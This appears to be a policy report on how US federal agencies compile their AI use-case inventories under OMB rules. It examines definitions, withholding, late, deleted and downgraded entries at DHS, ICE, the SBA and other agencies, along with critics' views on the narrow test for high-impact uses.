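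OMB limited some of the purposes. The scheduling purpose covers only meetings within government, and the help desk purpose covers only internal requests, so an agency that uses AI to book the public's appointments or sort public complaints needs a full entry. Drafting and summarizing have no such limit, though they are the tasks most likely to involve a chatbot in a decision about a person.

The agency also has to know how its staff use AI. When OMB issued its first 2025 instructions, FedScoop noted that employees with direct access to chatbots may find their own uses for them, and that the effect on the inventory was unclear. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency could not tell from its license count whether one of those employees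 had begun using the chatbot on case files.

The two commissions' tables contain no evidence of this, but they are too brief to show it if it had happened. Agencies do list some consequential document work separately. For example, the Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, listed two tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's executive orders against diversity programs.

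OMB justifies consolidated reporting by saying that AI has spread so widely through commercial software that reporting every instance individually is "impracticable". This is convincing for phone unlocking, since HHS's separate entry for it gave readers almost no information. It is less convincing for general chatbots, because staff can use the same license to write a party invitation or a letter refusing someone benefits.

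### Who published a commercial list

Besides the two commissions, at least three other agencies posted commercial lists for 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE) published one with estimated license counts. The General Services Administration (GSA) offers its list as a separate download. The Federal Reserve Board keeps individual and consolidated uses in separate files.

FedScoop reports that only "some agencies" shared such a list, and there appears to be no public tally of those that did not. An agency without a list may still have complied. It may have given its commercial tools full entries, since consolidated reporting is optional, or it may not use AI for any of the 20 purposes. But an agency that uses Copilot to draft documents and has published neither a list nor an entry has failed to comply, unless it has a legal ground for withholding the information.

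## What agencies decide for themselves

OMB writes the instructions for the inventory, but each agency applies them to its own systems. Agency officials decide whether a system is AI, whether the law lets them keep it secret, when to add or delete an entry, and whether a use is high-impact. OMB reviews what agencies submit and can catch a badly completed entry, but not a use that an agency never reported.

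### Whether a system is AI

The legal definition of AI comes from section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. Among other things, it covers systems that learn from data, handle unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or solve problems requiring human-like perception, planning or communication.

OMB has explained this definition the same way under both administrations. It excludes systems that only follow human-written rules and systems that learn only by repeating a practice exactly as they observed it. But no system is too simple to count, however few parameters its model has, and a system can be AI even if a person supervises everything it does.

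Suppose an agency wants to flag suspicious loan applications. If a statistical model learns from past frauds which applications to flag, the system is AI, even if the model uses only two variables. If staff write the rule themselves, such as flagging any firm that claims more employees than its tax filings show, the system is not AI and the agency can lawfully leave it out of the inventory, although an applicant whose loan was held up would notice no difference between the two systems.

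Auditors have found systems in agency inventories that are not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity uses in Homeland Security's inventory, and officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The department had reviewed new entries but did not check whether they described AI. In October 2024, it issued guidance that made an inventory manager in each part of the department responsible for accuracy and for consulting technical staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier review of 23 agencies, found similar errors in two other inventories.

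These mistakes made the inventory too long. Wrongful omissions are harder to find, because an auditor would have to search software that has no entry.

Agencies can also mislead readers when they change their minds about what counts as AI. Paromita Shah runs Just Futures Law, a legal group that campaigns against the surveillance of immigrants. In *Five Findings from an Analysis*, Shah (2025) reports that Homeland Security marked some uses as "retired" when it had decided that they were not AI. The label gave the impression that the department had stopped using the systems. It could have deleted the entries instead, because OMB lets agencies remove those that no longer meet its criteria.

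### What to withhold

An agency may remove a use from its public inventory if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. OMB's example is the Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. § 552, which lets people request government records but exempts several kinds, including classified information, trade secrets and some details of law enforcement techniques. If an exemption covers only part of an entry, the agency must publish the rest. For instance, a police agency might withhold the data behind a model but still name the tool and describe its purpose.

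OMB also bars agencies from withholding a use case merely because the public never deals with the system. Agencies can't withhold one to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment.

Outsiders have little way of checking whether agencies respect these limits. In 2024, OMB required a justification for each withheld use, and its form included the question "If yes, why?" The 2025 form omits that question, and the 2025 instructions don't mention a justification. OMB also stopped requiring aggregate metrics, so agencies no longer have to publish even a count of the withheld uses.

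An agency that withholds an inventory entry does not have to tell anyone outside the government. Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act has more protection, because they can appeal a refusal and then sue. A journalist could probably use the act to request the full list an agency sent to OMB, which would force the agency to defend what it had removed.

### Late and missing entries

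OMB tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to report a use. But in early 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* adds that the department documented 13 uses at least a year late, which may be among the 66.

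The Department of Homeland Security had no formal process for identifying, reviewing and validating what it reported, according to its inspector general, whom Biometric Update quotes in *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The department accepted the findings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*. The inspector general was counting uses that the department had to report, so the omissions appear to be breaches, even where the department added the entries later.

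Homeland Security's list grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active ones in 2024, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Some of that increase probably came from adding existing uses that the department hadn't listed before.

The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* (2026). This clearly breached the disclosure mandate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials could not tell auditors why, citing poor documentation and staff turnover.

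The agency's first inventory has seven entries. GAO also found that the agency had seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, and FedScoop quotes its description of one that tested whether AI could report fraud. If the seven entries are these seven projects, the pandemic-loan pilot that the inspector general found missing in September must be a separate project.

Even if the SBA signed its Palantir contract too late for the 2025 inventory, the work belongs in the next one. In July 2026, the SBA (2026) announced a wider campaign against pandemic-loan fraud "powered by Palantir software".

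A use can also go unlisted for months without anyone breaking a rule, because OMB requires only a yearly list. In May 2025, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. The news site 404 Media was the first to report on it. Homeland Security listed the app on January 28, 2026, the day of the deadline, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

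The same list was the department's first to name Palantir, whose products ICE uses to sort tips, write code and extract information for deportation officers from criminal records and warrants. The department also admitted that ICE had not finished assessing Mobile Fortify's impact or set up a way to appeal its results. These entries are good evidence that the inventory can reveal important information about controversial systems, even when it reflects badly on the agency.

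In January, Homeland Security listed ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. Its revised inventory in July listed the tool as in use since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). If that date is right, the January entry was wrong. The listed status mattered because OMB's nine questions about safeguards don't apply until a tool is in full operation.

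Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told FedScoop that ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not". But Bowman called the new entry a good disclosure because it named the vendor and described the risks and how ICE was reducing them.

The July revision came late. OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to show that they met the April 3 deadline for safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, asked what had happened in the meantime to high-impact tools whose entries did not show safeguards. The late entries don't show whether the safeguards were also delayed. Anex-Ries also thought other agencies could learn from the department's decision to revise its list before the next yearly deadline.

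### Deleted entries

In 2024, the State Department removed nine items from its public list, including a tool for analyzing the behavior of people who answered online surveys and a system for testing Facebook ads. It did not explain why, according to FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*. Several appear to have been duplicates, and another was a forecasting pilot the department had already shut down.

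About a week earlier, OMB had released draft instructions that barred agencies from deleting retired uses. Because these were only a draft, the deletions did not necessarily break a rule at the time. Under the final instructions, however, the department should have relisted any retired uses from its earlier inventories in December.

FedScoop found that the Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that can recognize faces, but the 2024 inventory did not. If the FBI had stopped using the service, the department should have kept the entry and marked it as retired. If the FBI was still using it, the department could have lawfully dropped the entry only if an exclusion applied or the law allowed secrecy. For example, one of the FBI's exempt intelligence elements might have taken over the work. The department does not appear to have given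 a reason, so the omission could be either a lawful exclusion or a breach.

In its July 2026 inventory revision, Homeland Security deleted its entry for AskTSA without giving a reason. The system, which helped airport security staff sort and summarize questions from the public, had been in operation since December 2024.

The uses that Homeland Security retired in its July revision include ICE's Hurricane Score, which had been in use since February 2019 and rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to evade the authorities. According to *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), a blog post from the Washington think tank New America, officers used the score to help justify detaining or monitoring people, but it was unclear how much weight they gave it. Under the 2025 rules, the department can delete the entry once it has listed the retirement in its next inventory.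 Anyone studying the score's effects will then have to rely on older editions.

### Whether a use is high-impact

An agency's decision about risk determines how much of an entry the public sees. Vought lists purposes for which AI is presumed high-impact, including facial recognition by law enforcement, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. An official can overrule the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the AI's output is not "a principal basis" for a decision or action. The agency then does not have to apply the safeguards or answer the nine questions about them, but it must publish a summary of its decision and reasons, as far as the law allows.

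In the 2025 inventory, agencies decided that 110 entries presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop. Homeland Security's January list had 46 such uses among its active systems, compared with 51 that it accepted as high-impact. For most of the 46, the department argued that the AI only supported a decision. For example, it wrote that Palantir's tool for deportation officers merely produced addresses in a standard format.

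That argument may be right for a particular tool, but having a person make the final decision is not enough to keep a tool from being high-impact. Vought writes that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An address tool could have a large effect on someone if officers went to the wrong home, even if the officers decided whom to look for.

Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, considers it confusing and a possible loophole. Risky AI usually informs a person's decision, so it can be hard to say whether its output was a principal basis for the decision. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to determine whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all, but that test would also cover many tools with little influence on the result.

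Homeland Security changed the status of several risky uses in July 2026:

| Use | Change | Department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travelers | Downgraded from high-impact; safeguard answers erased | None |
| A visa database with facial recognition | Downgraded from high-impact | It works as an advanced search tool, not as a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE's license plate reader | Moved from deployed back to pilot; safeguard answers removed | None |
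| The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine" for screening | Upgraded to high-impact | None |

Bowman said the change to CBP's identity tool may be "the most troubling" in the revision, because the agency had done the work on safeguards and then deleted the evidence. CBP was allowed to reconsider the tool's status, and did not have to answer the safeguard questions once it decided the tool was not high-impact. But Vought's memorandum requires a public justification for that decision, so CBP probably broke the rule unless it published one elsewhere. OMB may share the blame, because its 2025 instructions explain how to publish waivers but don't mention such decisions.

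ICE's license plate reader could be exempt from the safeguards as a pilot, but only if ICE limits its scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies the pilot. The tool became operational in September 2025. The SBA's fraud pilot might qualify for the same exemption, even if the inspector general is right that it is high-impact.

Disputes over these labels began before the current test. In 2024, under the Biden administration's rules, Homeland Security first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then lowered the share to 20% after downgrading several immigration tools. New America criticized the department for defining impact narrowly, although its final share was still above the 13% average at other agencies.

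The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, believes agencies have been too cautious. In August 2026, its director, Scott Kupor, advised them that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion because a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets a job.

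Kupor's condition would be a safeguard if officials reviewed each file as thoroughly as they would without the AI. But agencies often buy such tools to save reviewing time, and an official who reads only the summary may never notice what it left out. Kupor reminded agencies that they can still adopt AI if they label it high-impact. They would have to test it first and monitor its effects, which seems reasonable for software that helps decide who gets a government job.
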